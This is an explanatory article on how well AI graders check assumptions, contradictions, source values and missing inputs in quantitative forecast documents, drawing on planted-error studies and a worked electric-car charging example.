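# Can AI graders check the assumptions behind quantitative forecasts?

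## Forecast documents, their assumptions and the AI grader

A quantitative forecast is a numerical prediction of something nobody has observed yet, such as next winter's flu cases or a city's demand for electricity in 2030. Forecasters usually publish it in a *forecast document*, which contains the text, tables and charts that present the prediction and the reasoning behind it. A good deal of public spending depends on such documents. As of 2021, the UK's 17 central government departments had nearly 1,000 business-critical models in use, according to *Quality assurance of models* (2023), a guide from the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog. In government models, its auditors keep finding poor data, unrealistic or over-optimistic assumptions, and too little *sensitivity analysis*, which means recalculating a forecast with different inputs to see how much the result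 changes.

Finding such weaknesses requires reading the whole document with some suspicion, and language models now do part of that work. An *AI grader* is a language model that is asked to find faults in a document or to score it. It may have tools such as a code interpreter or web search. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) write that AI peer review in science reached production scale this year, but that methods for testing the reviewers lag behind.

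### The parts of a forecast document

A forecast document contains inputs, a calculation, a result, and a claim about how uncertain the result is. An *input* is a number that the calculation needs, such as a starting value or a growth rate. The calculation is often called a model. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's official manual on quality in government analysis, defines a model as a tool that combines quantitative methods with assumptions to turn input data into numerical estimates.

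An *assumption* is anything the forecast takes as given, such as the value of an input, the shape of a curve or the decision to leave something out. The National Audit Office uses the word about as broadly. For its auditors, an assumption may be a number or a method, such as a way of extrapolating a trend, and they sometimes find assumptions in adjustments that somebody made to the output outside the model.

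Epidemiologists have gone furthest in specifying what a forecast document should contain. In *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) drew up a checklist with a panel of modellers and model users. It covers the target of the forecast, the origin of the input data, the type of model and its assumptions, the code (or a reason for withholding it), the time horizon and the uncertainty. They also separate a forecast, which predicts what will happen, from a "what if" projection, which describes what would happen under certain conditions. A grader has to distinguish the two because, if growth slows, a forecast that relied on fast growth was wrong, while a projection that began "if growth stays at this rate" may still be sound.

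As an invented example, take a city whose planners want to know whether a planned network of public chargers will be large enough for the electric cars of 2030. (One gigawatt-hour, or GWh, is a million kilowatt-hours.) Their forecast document contains these figures:

| Item | Value in the document |
|---|---|
| Electric cars in the city, 2025 | 20,000 |
| Growth in the number of electric cars | 25% a year |
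| Electric cars in the city, 2030 | 61,035 |
| Distance driven per car | 12,000 km a year |
| Energy used | 0.18 kWh per km |
| Forecast of public charging, 2030 | 39.6 GWh |
| Planned public charging network | 45 GWh a year |

The planners conclude that the network is enough, but their document has four faults. It omits an input that the result depends on, gives a different growth rate in the summary than in the table, includes no sensitivity analysis, and miscopies the 2025 car count from its source. The table looks normal at first sight, and its compounding is correct (20,000 × 1.25⁵ = 61,035).

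The forecast also rests on assumptions that may turn out to be fine. The planners assume that growth will hold steady for five years, that a car in 2030 will use as much energy per kilometre as a car today, and that they can ignore drivers who come in from outside and charge in the city. Reporting all of these as errors would make the four real faults harder to find, but never mentioning them would leave out the part of the review that probably matters most to the city.

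### Scores, flags and how to count them

Some AI graders return a score. *TFRBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting systems, uses Google's Gemini-3-Pro to score the reasoning behind forecasts from 1 to 5 on four separate points, including whether the numbers agree with the reasoning. Separate scores can show that a forecast follows its reasoning but is still wrong. On a dataset of daily solar figures, forecasts from an older model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, scored 4.4 for agreement between reasoning and numbers but only 2.4 for forecasting correctness, a difference that an overall score of about 3 would hide.

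Other graders return a list of flags, each of which points to a place in the document and explains what is wrong there. Flags are more useful to someone who has to fix the forecast or decide whether to rely on it, because a person can go and look at each one. They also make the grader itself measurable. The *detection rate* is the share of the real faults that the grader finds (statisticians call it recall). A *false alarm* is a flag where there is no fault. *Precision* is the share of the flags that point to real faults:

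- detection rate = real faults found ÷ all real faults
- precision = flags that point to real faults ÷ all flags

Suppose a grader raises six flags on the electric-car document. Three correctly identify three of its four faults, one each, and the other three are false alarms. The grader's detection rate is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, and its precision is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. Either number is easy to raise alone. A grader can find every fault by flagging every line, or get perfect precision by flagging only one obvious fault.

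Real reviewers differ both in the share of errors they find and in how often their flags are right. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found this in a test on 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 known errors. Human reviewers found 44% of the reasoning errors, such as contradictions between distant paragraphs, and about 85% of their flags were right. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model long since surpassed by newer ones, found 57%, but only about 28% of its flags were right. Which is the better reviewer depends on how much harm a missed error would do and on who has to read the flags.

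A published detection rate can depend heavily on what counts as finding a fault. In the study by He and colleagues, a model got credit only if it picked out the faulty sentence and named the right type of error. Zubeldia and colleagues had a panel of three language models read each review and vote on whether it had caught the error.

In statistics, "false-positive rate" usually means the share of sound items that a test wrongly flags. Zubeldia and colleagues use it for the share of flags that are clearly false. If the electric-car document had 60 sound statements, the three false alarms above would give a false-positive rate of 5% by the usual definition and 50% by theirs. Comparing two graders on this number therefore requires knowing which denominator each tester used.

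### Four places where the answer can lie

Before trusting a flag, or the absence of one, it helps to know what evidence could confirm it. That evidence may come from the document alone, the model or its code, the source data, or knowledge of the field. Human auditors already use a similar list. The National Audit Office's *Framework to review models* (2022) includes questions about whether the modellers have documented their assumptions, whether an independent recalculation gives the same result, whether the data "agree to source", and whether the assumptions are reasonable.

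A *document-only check* uses only the document's text, tables and charts. In an example from He and colleagues, a report's opening pages put the growth in passenger numbers at 10.9%, while a later table puts it at 5.7%. The document is enough to show that something is wrong, though it may not show which figure is right. This kind of check can find three of the four faults in the electric-car document: the missing input, the two growth rates and the absent sensitivity analysis.

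Some checks that use only the document don't need a language model. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) includes a test manuscript with 40 violations of a journal's rules. A rule-based program could decide all but nine, and only four of those nine required reading a statement and judging what it covered. The other five involved page layout, the placement of a section and one lookup in a reference file. The split would probably differ for forecasts, which have fewer formatting rules and more arithmetic, but a script that adds up columns is cheaper to run than an AI grader and gives the same answer every time.

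A reviewer who has the model or its code can rerun the forecast. The National Audit Office suggests rebuilding the calculation in different software and comparing the results, or entering extreme values to see whether the output responds sensibly. If the city planners released their spreadsheet, a reviewer could see exactly how they got from 61,035 cars to 39.6 GWh.

Rerunning a forecast shows that the result follows from the inputs, but not that the inputs are right. Zubeldia and colleagues describe a similar gap in mathematics, where a derivation can be consistent throughout but start from a wrong equation. The Government Analysis Function makes a related distinction between *verification*, which tests whether an analysis meets its specification, and *validation*, which tests whether it suits its intended purpose. A spreadsheet with no calculation errors can therefore pass verification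 but fail validation.

The 2025 car count is a *source-dependent value*, a number that a reviewer can confirm or refute only by checking its source. Every later figure in the table is consistent with 20,000, so a grader that has only the document is unlikely to find the mistake. There is good evidence that AI graders often miss errors of this kind. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in recent astrophysics papers and gave the papers to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions but no access to the works cited. The model found about 80% of the numerical errors, which were mostly visible within the paper, but only 18% of the errors in what the paper reported from its sources. A system that had to download and read the cited papers found 47% of those citation errors.

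Some questions about a forecast cannot be settled from the document or its sources and require knowledge of the field. Sometimes the answer is definite. An accountant knows that a price-to-earnings ratio is not a price-to-book ratio, for example, and confusing the two is one of the mix-ups in the test by He and colleagues. It is harder to judge whether electric cars in a particular city can keep growing at 25% a year. That requires some idea of how car sales, incomes and subsidies have moved in similar places, and two competent specialists might disagree. The National Audit Office asks its reviewers at the outset whether they have the skills needed to review the model they are given, and it is fair to ask the same about a language model.

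Whether a grader needs the source data to check an assumption depends on what it has already learned about the field. When Zubeldia and colleagues repeated their test on machine-learning papers, three leading models without access to the cited works each found on average 47% of the citation errors, against 17% in astrophysics. Part of the difference arose because a reader familiar with the field could reject 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors without opening the source, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, against 4 of 45 in astrophysics. (The AI model Claude sorted the errors in a single pass, so the counts are rough.) Most of the gain came because the models had learned the machine-learning literature better. By contrast, a grader is unlikely to have learned the city's 2025 car count, which is a local figure.

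### Questions that only the outcome settles

A forecast could pass all of these checks and still be wrong. Nobody will know before the end of 2030 how much electricity the city's public chargers deliver that year. In *Model Transparency and Validation*, a set of recommendations for health care models, Eddy, Hollingworth and Caro (2012) list five ways to validate a model. Experts can judge whether it looks reasonable, programmers can check the code, and analysts can compare its results with those of other models, with real-world results, or with events that happen afterwards, which tests its *predictive validity*. They rank the last two as the strongest.

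People often have to do without predictive validity. *Validation of the Prevention Impacts Simulation Model (PRISM)*, which concerns a simulation of health policies, reports tests of the other four kinds of validity but not this one, because ten or more years of follow-up data did not exist. *Decision models in type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a systematic review, found that 11 of 14 modelling studies reported some validation, but none demonstrated predictive validity.

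An AI grader therefore usually judges the reasoning without the result, and some researchers withhold the result deliberately. *SEER* (2026), which describes a system that forecasts from news events, used a language model to compare the written reasoning of rival forecasters. The model received the events that had occurred but not the true values, so that knowing the values would not bias its assessment of the reasoning.

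*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model's scores for reasoning predict forecast accuracy. GPT-4o scored more than 55,000 written explanations from a forecasting tournament on sixty patterns, such as the use of past frequencies or a habit of oversimplifying. The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with how each forecast did against the crowd, so it accounted for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. On the part of the data where the researchers could compare the model with human raters, the correlation was 0.23 for the model's score and 0.07 for the human ratings.

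Luck explains some of that weakness, because two wrong inputs can cancel. The city's chargers could deliver almost exactly 39.6 GWh in 2030 even though the document deserved to fail its review. When Karvetski and colleagues averaged each forecaster's results over many questions, which gave luck more chance to even out, the correlation between explanation scores and accuracy rose to 0.51. The National Audit Office also has reviewers check a model's track record by comparing its past outputs with what happened. The planners' document contains no earlier forecasts, so a grader would have to ask for them to make this comparison.

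## Setting up the grader and testing it with planted errors

Anyone setting up an AI grader has to choose a model, decide how much of the document it reads at once, write its instructions, and decide whether it can run code or open the cited sources. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from tests with *planted errors*, which are faults that researchers deliberately put into a document to see whether a reviewer finds them. Because researchers know how many errors they planted, they can calculate what share of them a grader found, which they can't do for the faults in an ordinary document because the total is unknown.

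The most detailed comparison is by Zubeldia and colleagues, who planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review), 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors were numerical, mathematical, in what a paper reports from its sources, or general, such as a contradiction between methods and results. Each type came in three severities. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal of a figure in the abstract but not in the body, a clear one might swap two digits, and a blatant one might leave percentages that add up to 115%.

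Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Six came from giving each of three plain language models a one-sentence request and, separately, detailed instructions. Two came from doing the same with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run programs and download papers. Three were AI reviewers that anyone can use. The last was the team's own system, Skepthical, which has separate modules to check the numbers, the mathematics, the citations and everything else.

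### Which model

The choice of model made the largest difference. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%, a gap of 49 points. On the machine-learning papers the gap was 53 points. Better instructions helped the weaker models most, but they still found fewer errors than the stronger ones. The table shows the share of planted errors found, listing astrophysics first and machine learning second. The middle column comes from an extra test with shorter instructions.

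| Grader | One-sentence request | 471-word instructions | Full instructions (5,946 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% / 64% | 69% / 76% | 61% / 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% / 44% | 53% / 66% | 53% / 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% / 11% | 21% / 49% | 37% / 51% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 29% / 34% | 53% / 67% | 61% / 73% |

A model built for reviewing is not necessarily a safer choice. Two of the public reviewers were small models that their developers had trained for the task, and both found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

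Newer models don't always find more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found the most, 71, while Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 and the older Opus 4.6 found 59. Litvak warns against reading much into small gaps, but the result is a reason to test again before switching versions. A higher price didn't guarantee better results either. The commercial service Refine.ink cost about $50 a paper and found 57 errors, whereas GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents.

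If there is money for a second review, it is probably better to use a different model than to run the same one again. When Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times each, the repeat runs found no additional errors, but all the systems together found 93 of the 100. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a similar result in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, where six models together found 83% of the planted errors and the best one alone found 72%. Neither study measured how many false alarms the extra models added.

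### The whole document or pieces of it

Language models can take in very long documents, but they tend to review them less well than short ones. On He and colleagues' financial documents, a score combining detection rate and precision fell from 40% to 17% as the length grew from 2,500 to 50,200 words. The models in that test are now old, so the drop may be smaller today.

Splitting the document is the obvious remedy, but a grader that sees one piece at a time can miss information in the others. RoastMyPost, a free web tool for checking blog posts, has this problem because it splits most posts into pieces. It runs a separate checker for each of five tasks: looking up facts on the web, looking for fallacies, recalculating simple arithmetic, testing whether links work, and comparing percentage forecasts with the output of an AI forecasting tool. Narrow checkers are convenient because a developer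 can test each one separately and a user can switch off the bad ones.

Users found real mistakes with RoastMyPost but also reported many false alarms. One user's introduction drew repeated complaints about leaps of logic, apparently because the fallacy checker had not been given the second half of the post, which contained the justifications. The developer agreed that splitting posts up often caused the fact checker's mistakes as well. RoastMyPost already had a final step in which a model is given the full post and removes weak comments, but it did not remove these errors. A grader could make the same mistake with a forecast document, since planners often state a growth rate on one page and defend it in an appendix.

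Nguyen and colleagues tested a compromise in which the model reads a paper one passage at a time, along with the neighbouring text and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. With GPT-5.5, this method found 71.6% of the planted errors, compared with 59.8% for a single request about the whole paper. With Claude Opus 4.7, it found 68.1%, compared with 54.3%. GPT-5.5's detection rate rose from 67% to 83% for false claims, but only from 46% to 47% for errors inside a single equation, which a reader can catch without the summary.

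Some of that advantage comes from writing more. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the passage-by-passage system averaged 19 comments a paper and the single request about four. Another system they tested had separate agents read the sections in parallel. It found 21% of the errors, while a single request to the same model found 31%. They think this is because the system reports only the five to ten most important points. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on 115 papers with one planted error each. The reviewer sometimes noted an error in its log but left it out of the final review. These results are a reason to ask a grader for every fault it finds, keep its log, and select the important faults later.

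The grader can read a document as short as the electric-car forecast all at once, so none of this is needed. For a hundred-page report, the running summary should at least list every input with its value and page number, and the grader should recheck each flag against the full text.

### An open request or a list of questions

A request such as "review this forecast" leaves the model to decide what to look for. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two open models found 12% of 145 errors with an ordinary review request and 22% when told to verify the content. Much of the benefit seems to come from naming the kinds of error. The 471-word instructions in the table mostly list four things to examine, with a short example of each, yet they produced most of the full version's improvement. With GPT-5.5 on astrophysics, they did better than the full version. They also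 produced more false alarms on astrophysics, which made up 17–27% of the plain models' flags, against 3–6% with the full instructions.

A list can go further and include *presence checks*, which are yes-or-no questions about whether one named item is in the document, such as "Does the document state how far the average car drives in a year?" Medical researchers have long used such lists. One of them, PRISMA 2020, sets out what a systematic review (a study that gathers all the evidence on a question) should report. Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, had ten models judge ten published reviews against it and compared the answers with those of human assessors. The models were right about 79% of the time with the checklist and 45% without it. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since a model without the checklist presumably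 had to recall what each item required. The checklist's format made no measurable difference.

In a later test on 120 reviews, Kataoka and colleagues used one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which was right 78% of the time overall. It correctly identified 95.1% of the items that were present in a review, but only 49.3% of those that were missing. (Kataoka and colleagues report these two figures as sensitivity and specificity, because they count a present item as a positive.) The second figure is the relevant one for somebody who wants to know what a forecast leaves out.

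Qwen3-Max's misses were very uneven across items. It noticed about three-quarters of the missing sensitivity analyses, but for fourteen items it missed every omission. In 68 reviews, for instance, the assessors found no proper definition of the outcomes on which data were collected, and the model accepted all 68. This is probably because almost every review says something about its outcomes, so a model that looks for a mention will find one. Whoever writes the list for a forecast should therefore ask for a specific value and its unit, because a question like "Does the document discuss energy use?" is too easy to satisfy.

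GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern in the test on ten reviews. It noticed 85.7% of the omissions but recognised only 77.2% of the items that were present. Kataoka and colleagues suggest models like Qwen3-Max for a first screening, but GPT-5's pattern would be better for a reviewer looking for omissions. The reviewer can correct a wrong "missing" by finding the item, but would have no reason to check an item wrongly marked "present".

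Requiring a quotation for every "yes" may also help. When a model in Skepthical searches for numerical errors, it has to quote the passage, and the program discards the finding if the quotation is not in the paper. Zubeldia and colleagues also kept one agent in Skepthical that reads the paper without a checklist, to pick up concerns that the list leaves out. A forecast grader could similarly end with an open request for any other concerns.

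### Running code and opening the sources

There is a strong case for letting the grader run code, because a forecast is mostly arithmetic. With the full instructions, Claude Code found 91.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, the highest rate of the twelve systems. The same model without tools found 79.1%. For mathematical errors, the rates were 71% with tools and 55% without. On the machine-learning papers, which contained less mathematics to check, the tools made no significant difference.

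With the one-sentence request, Claude Code read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any scripts, and it found fewer errors than the model without tools. It wrote 21 longer scripts when given the full instructions. The instructions for a forecast grader should therefore list the calculations to rerun.

The same problem was worse for cited works. Claude Code could download papers, and its full instructions included checking citations, but according to the logs it never retrieved one. Skepthical retrieves the cited papers as a fixed step that no model can skip. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while none of the other eleven systems found more than 26.7%.

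This lead disappeared on the machine-learning papers, where Skepthical found 53.3% of the citation errors and three systems that relied on the model's training found between 57.8% and 60.0%. Skepthical's rate had barely changed, but the other systems had caught up, mainly because the models' training already covered the machine-learning literature. Training is much less likely to cover the local figures in a forecast, so retrieval is probably worth paying for in most cases.

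Skepthical took about 24 minutes and cost $2.41 per paper, compared with about two minutes and $0.55 for a plain model with full instructions. It also checks at most 13 cited claims per paper, and most of the errors its citation module missed were in claims it never selected for checking. A forecast has fairly few inputs, so a grader can avoid this problem by listing them all first and then opening the source of each.

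### Planting errors in one's own forecasts

Most of these rates come from scientific papers, and a grader may do better or worse on a forecast of electricity demand. Repeating the experiment on the kind of forecast the grader will review would show how well it does there. Researchers have also run the experiment on a health-economic model.

The tester starts with a few forecasts that somebody has already checked carefully, and keeps a clean copy of each. Every planted fault then goes into a separate copy, with a note of what changed and why it is wrong. For a corrected version of the electric-car document, the faults could look like this:

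| Fault | Edit | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input | Delete the energy used per kilometre everywhere | The document |
| Contradiction | Change 61,035 cars to 61,350 in the text but not in the table | The document |
| No sensitivity analysis | Delete the sensitivity analysis and all mentions of it | The document |
| Wrong source value | Change 12,000 km to 13,000 km everywhere and recalculate the forecast | The source of the driving distance |
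| Unreasonable assumption | Raise growth to 60% a year and recalculate everything | Knowledge of the car market |

The recalculation in the last two rows matters because, if the tester changed the distance in only one place, the grader could catch the fault as a contradiction. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the grader can check sources. Zubeldia and colleagues used a program that rejected any edit unless the text it replaced appeared exactly once in the paper. This rule makes the fault's location clear, but it works better for local errors than for a wrong input used throughout a forecast.

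Planting one error per copy keeps the result easy to interpret. Zubeldia and colleagues put four errors in each copy to save money. They found that the grader's chance of finding an error did not depend measurably on how severe the other three were, but they could not rule out that the mere presence of other errors matters. A private test would save little by combining errors, since three runs on each of 20 copies would cost about $33 at their $0.55 per review.

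The clean copies show what the grader flags when nobody has planted a fault. Some of these flags will be false alarms and some will be real faults that everybody missed, so a person has to read them. If the grader makes the same complaint about the clean copy as about the copy with the planted fault, it did not find the planted fault and should get no credit for it.

Somebody also has to decide whether each flag describes the planted fault. A language model can do most of this work if it has the tester's notes. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, one of the researchers checked 132 decisions by a panel of models without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with it on 127. In the other five, the panel had counted a detection that the researcher rejected, so a tester who relies on a model should expect it to slightly overstate how many planted faults the grader caught.

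Repeated runs show whether a grader is consistent. If it finds a fault in only one run out of three, it will often miss that fault in practice. However, repeating a test on the same 20 faults does not make the test larger. If a grader finds 15 of the 20, its true detection rate for such faults could plausibly be from 53% to 89% (a 95% confidence interval). If it finds 75 of 100, the range narrows to 66–82%. A small test can therefore identify a bad grader but can't show which of two good graders is better.

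The planted errors also need to be hard enough to find. Litvak had to discard a first set because the models found the errors too easily, and made a harder set partly by deleting text. The seven errors that no system found were all deletions, so a test without deletions would make a grader look better than it is.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) automates the creation of errors that are hard to find. The benchmark contains 713 altered copies of machine-learning papers, each with one planted error; some papers appear twice, with different errors. A language model first lists a paper's main claims and then, for each claim, rewrites one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds. The same model then discards errors that look too easy, tries to find the rest in the altered paper, and discards any it finds. Only 5% of the errors GPT-5 wrote survived all the steps. Human annotators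 examined 118 of the final errors and judged 110 of them valid.

This design suits forecasts because the planted errors target the conclusion. The city's planners conclude that a 45 GWh network is enough, so a tester could ask a model to write a plausible error that hides demand above 45 GWh. The model that writes the errors should not be the one under test. It may recognise its own style of error, which could raise its score, but the filter has also removed the errors it was able to find, which could lower it. Xi and colleagues left out tests of models on their own errors when they ranked the models.

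The best model in the test, GPT-5, found 39.1% of the errors when it could name up to ten suspicious passages, and 9% when only its first choice counted. These rates are low partly because the filter was strict. A detection rate depends on how hard the planted errors are to find, so it is more useful for comparing graders on the same set of errors than for predicting how many real faults a grader will find.

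### How planted errors differ from real ones

Planted errors can be recognizably artificial. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had a language model write 1,164 contradictions into AI papers and asked human raters to read 50 of them. The raters judged that 34% did not flow from one sentence to the next, although only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. Nguyen and colleagues raise the less visible problem that a model may tend to write the kinds of error that other models notice.

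Teo and colleagues also tested their reviewing system on real errors, in papers withdrawn by their authors. It found 26% of these errors by a lenient standard and 16% by a strict one, compared with more than 70% of the planted contradictions that concerned a paper's main claims. The comparison is not entirely fair, because most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, and some of the authors' notes were too vague to match against a review. Even so, a drop this large suggests that planted errors can make a grader look much better than it is.

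The mix of planted errors can also differ from the mix in real documents. He and colleagues counted the errors in 50 real financial documents and found that 18% were reasoning errors, compared with 27% in their benchmark, where they had deliberately raised the share. Reweighting GPT-4o's results to match the real mix raises its overall detection rate only from about 65% to 68%. The correction would be much larger for a grader that finds nearly all contradictions but hardly any wrong source values, so it is safer to report a separate rate for each type of error.

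The financial experts who worked with He and colleagues started with mistakes common in real documents and had the model write variations on them. A forecasting team can do the same with its own record of corrections. It can also give the grader old drafts from before anyone found the mistakes, which is better because it tests the grader on real errors with known answers.

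## Finding inputs the forecast does not state

Nobody outside the team can check an input that a forecast document leaves out. The omission is easy to overlook because the stated numbers can all be correct. The electric-car document gives the car count, the driving distance and the energy used per kilometre, but the forecast also depends on another number, which the planners never mention.

### Writing the forecast as a formula

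A grader can find the missing number by rebuilding the calculation:

1. Write the forecast as a formula, with units, starting from the quantity it predicts.
2. List every quantity in the formula, including any that go into calculating the others.
3. Run a presence check on each quantity separately, and quote the passage that gives its value.
4. Put the stated values into the formula, compare the answer with the published forecast, and solve for whatever is missing.

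For the electric-car document, the formula is:

public charging in 2030 = cars in 2030 × distance per car × energy per km × share of charging done at public chargers

The number of cars in 2030 has a formula of its own, which is the number in 2025 multiplied by (1 + growth rate)⁵. The presence checks then give this result:

| Quantity | Value in the document |
|---|---|
| Cars in 2025 | 20,000 |
| Growth rate | 25% a year |
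| Cars in 2030 | 61,035 |
| Distance per car | 12,000 km a year |
| Energy per km | 0.18 kWh |
| Share of charging done at public chargers | Absent |
| Public charging in 2030 | 39.6 GWh |

The last step supplies the missing value:

- 61,035 × 12,000 km × 0.18 kWh per km = 131.8 GWh
- 39.6 GWh ÷ 131.8 GWh = 0.30

The cars will use 131.8 GWh a year, so the planners seem to have assumed that drivers get 30% of it from public chargers and the rest at home or at work. Their conclusion depends on this number, because a share of just over 34% would use the public network's entire 45 GWh capacity. This calculation doesn't show whether 30% is reasonable.

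Checking the units would not have caught the missing share, because a share has no unit. If the planners had left out the energy used per kilometre instead, the formula would have produced kilometres rather than kilowatt-hours, and the gap would have been obvious. Only the arithmetic shows that something is missing, because the answer comes out more than three times too high.

The same method works for inputs that are not simple multipliers. If the document gave both car counts but no growth rate, the grader could calculate the rate as (61,035 ÷ 20,000)^(1/5) − 1, or 25%.

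However, a grader can work out only one unknown number from one published result. The planners might have used a public share of 27% and assumed that charging wastes a tenth of the electricity, since 0.27 ÷ 0.9 is also 0.30. So the grader should report that the forecast implies a factor of 0.30 and give the public share as the likely explanation. A round number makes a single missing input more plausible, whereas a factor of 0.287 could just as easily come from several inputs or an arithmetic mistake.

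If the document also reported that public chargers delivered 8.6 GWh in 2025, the same calculation would give a share of 20% for that year. The grader could then point out that the planners expect the share to rise by half in five years, which is a much more interesting assumption than a fixed 30%.

The method fails when the document doesn't contain enough of the calculation for the grader to rebuild it. A large simulation may have hundreds of inputs that interact, and a forecast based on an expert's judgement may have no formula. The grader can still check for named items in such a document, but it can't use the arithmetic to confirm that nothing else is missing. To confirm that for a simulation, it would need the code.

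### Why "is anything missing?" is a poor question

A simpler method would be to give the grader the document and ask whether anything is missing, but language models have done badly at much easier versions of this task. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the deleted lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. A simple program could get every answer right, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score (which combines detection rate and precision) of 71%. GPT-4o averaged 42%.

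The models were far better at finding added lines than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, three of the models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. On deletions, the same three scored between 30% and 74% on poems and between 29% and 36% on code.

The likely explanation is that language models use attention, a mechanism that picks out the relevant parts of a text, and a deleted line leaves nothing to pick out. Fu and colleagues tested this by putting the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67% to 83%. A reviewer can't do the same, because placing the marker requires knowing where the gap is.

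Those models are now old, and current ones would probably do better at comparing two texts. But a forecast reviewer has no complete original to compare the forecast with, and Fu and colleagues warn that the scores they report may overstate what models can do without one.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI graders on a task closer to a real review. Some doctors now use AI software that listens to a consultation and writes the medical note. Companies check these notes with an AI grader, which reads both the transcript and the note. To test whether such graders notice omissions, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. In 298 pairs the error is a deleted fact, such as a patient's allergy, and in the other 202 it is something added or altered.

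One study tested how often eight versions of a grader, all using the same OpenAI model, scored a flawed note below the same note without the flaw. A tie counted as half, so guessing would give 0.50. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

In practice a grader sees one note and has no clean copy to compare it with. The grader version with the best omission score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Two versions that answered yes or no flagged more than 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean notes.

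Fox and colleagues then looked at the usual ways to improve a grader:

- Telling it to check for completeness as well as accuracy made it flag more notes, both flawed and clean.
- Asking for a score out of ten instead of a yes or no made it flag fewer of both.
- Asking eight times and combining the answers raised the omission score by 0.04 on average.
- Rewording the instructions helped in one case. A grader already in commercial use found 26% of the omissions instead of 13% after they added an explicit instruction to report them, but it still flagged 12% of clean notes.
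- A program that rewrites prompts automatically found some that did better in development, but the gains disappeared on new notes.

These results were obtained with the model's extended reasoning turned off, to keep costs realistic. Setting it to high raised one version's omission score from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the notes, but its score on added and altered content seemed to rise too, so the gap remained. Two of the versions showed the same gap with a Google model, although one of them found about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms. A current model with extensive reasoning would probably beat the main results, but there is no sign that more reasoning alone solves the problem.

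People may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as other errors. That was a different task, so the comparison is loose.

### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues detected omissions better when they had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, instead of asking what was missing. This replaces a single broad question with several dozen checks, each for one specific fact.

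In the first of two methods, one model lists the important facts without seeing the note, and another removes weak entries and grades how much each fact matters. A model then decides whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean notes.

The other method is a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and check them within one answer. The automatic rewriting program produced this prompt, which worked only after Fox and colleagues allowed the model to reason. It found 36.9% of the notes with an omission and flagged 6.2% of the clean ones, at about a tenth of the cost ($0.046 versus $0.45 a note). However, it outputs only a score, while the more expensive system names the missing fact, which is much more useful to someone who has to correct the note.

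Even at the better of these rates, the grader misses more than six in ten flawed notes. The method is still worth copying, and the details of the experiment help show how.

When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary grader the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, they got about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a separate verdict on every fact. A forecast grader should therefore fill in a table like the one above, with a value or "absent" in every row, before it judges the forecast as a whole.

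Averaging the verdicts loses much of the information. A typical note had about 38 facts on its list, so one omission barely changed the average. On part of the data, flagging notes whose average fell below a cut-off caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same number of false alarms. Similarly, a forecast that states nine of its ten inputs would score 90%, even if nobody could reproduce the result without the tenth.

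Some judgement of importance is still necessary. When Fox and colleagues extended the rule to less important facts, it flagged 59% of the flawed notes but also 36% of the clean ones, because good notes leave out minor details. Forecast documents also leave out inputs that readers don't need stated, such as the number of days in a year.

Both methods nearly always missed the deletion when the note restated the deleted fact elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the more expensive system flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. A remark like "most drivers charge at home" could hide a missing input in a forecast in the same way, since it alludes to the share of charging done in public without giving a number. Rebuilding the calculation avoids this problem because it requires a number for that share.

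Listing facts also made the more expensive system worse at noticing added or altered content, where it scored 0.66. That makes sense, because a false statement doesn't remove any of the facts on the list. A search for missing inputs therefore can't replace a search for wrong ones, and the two should run separately.

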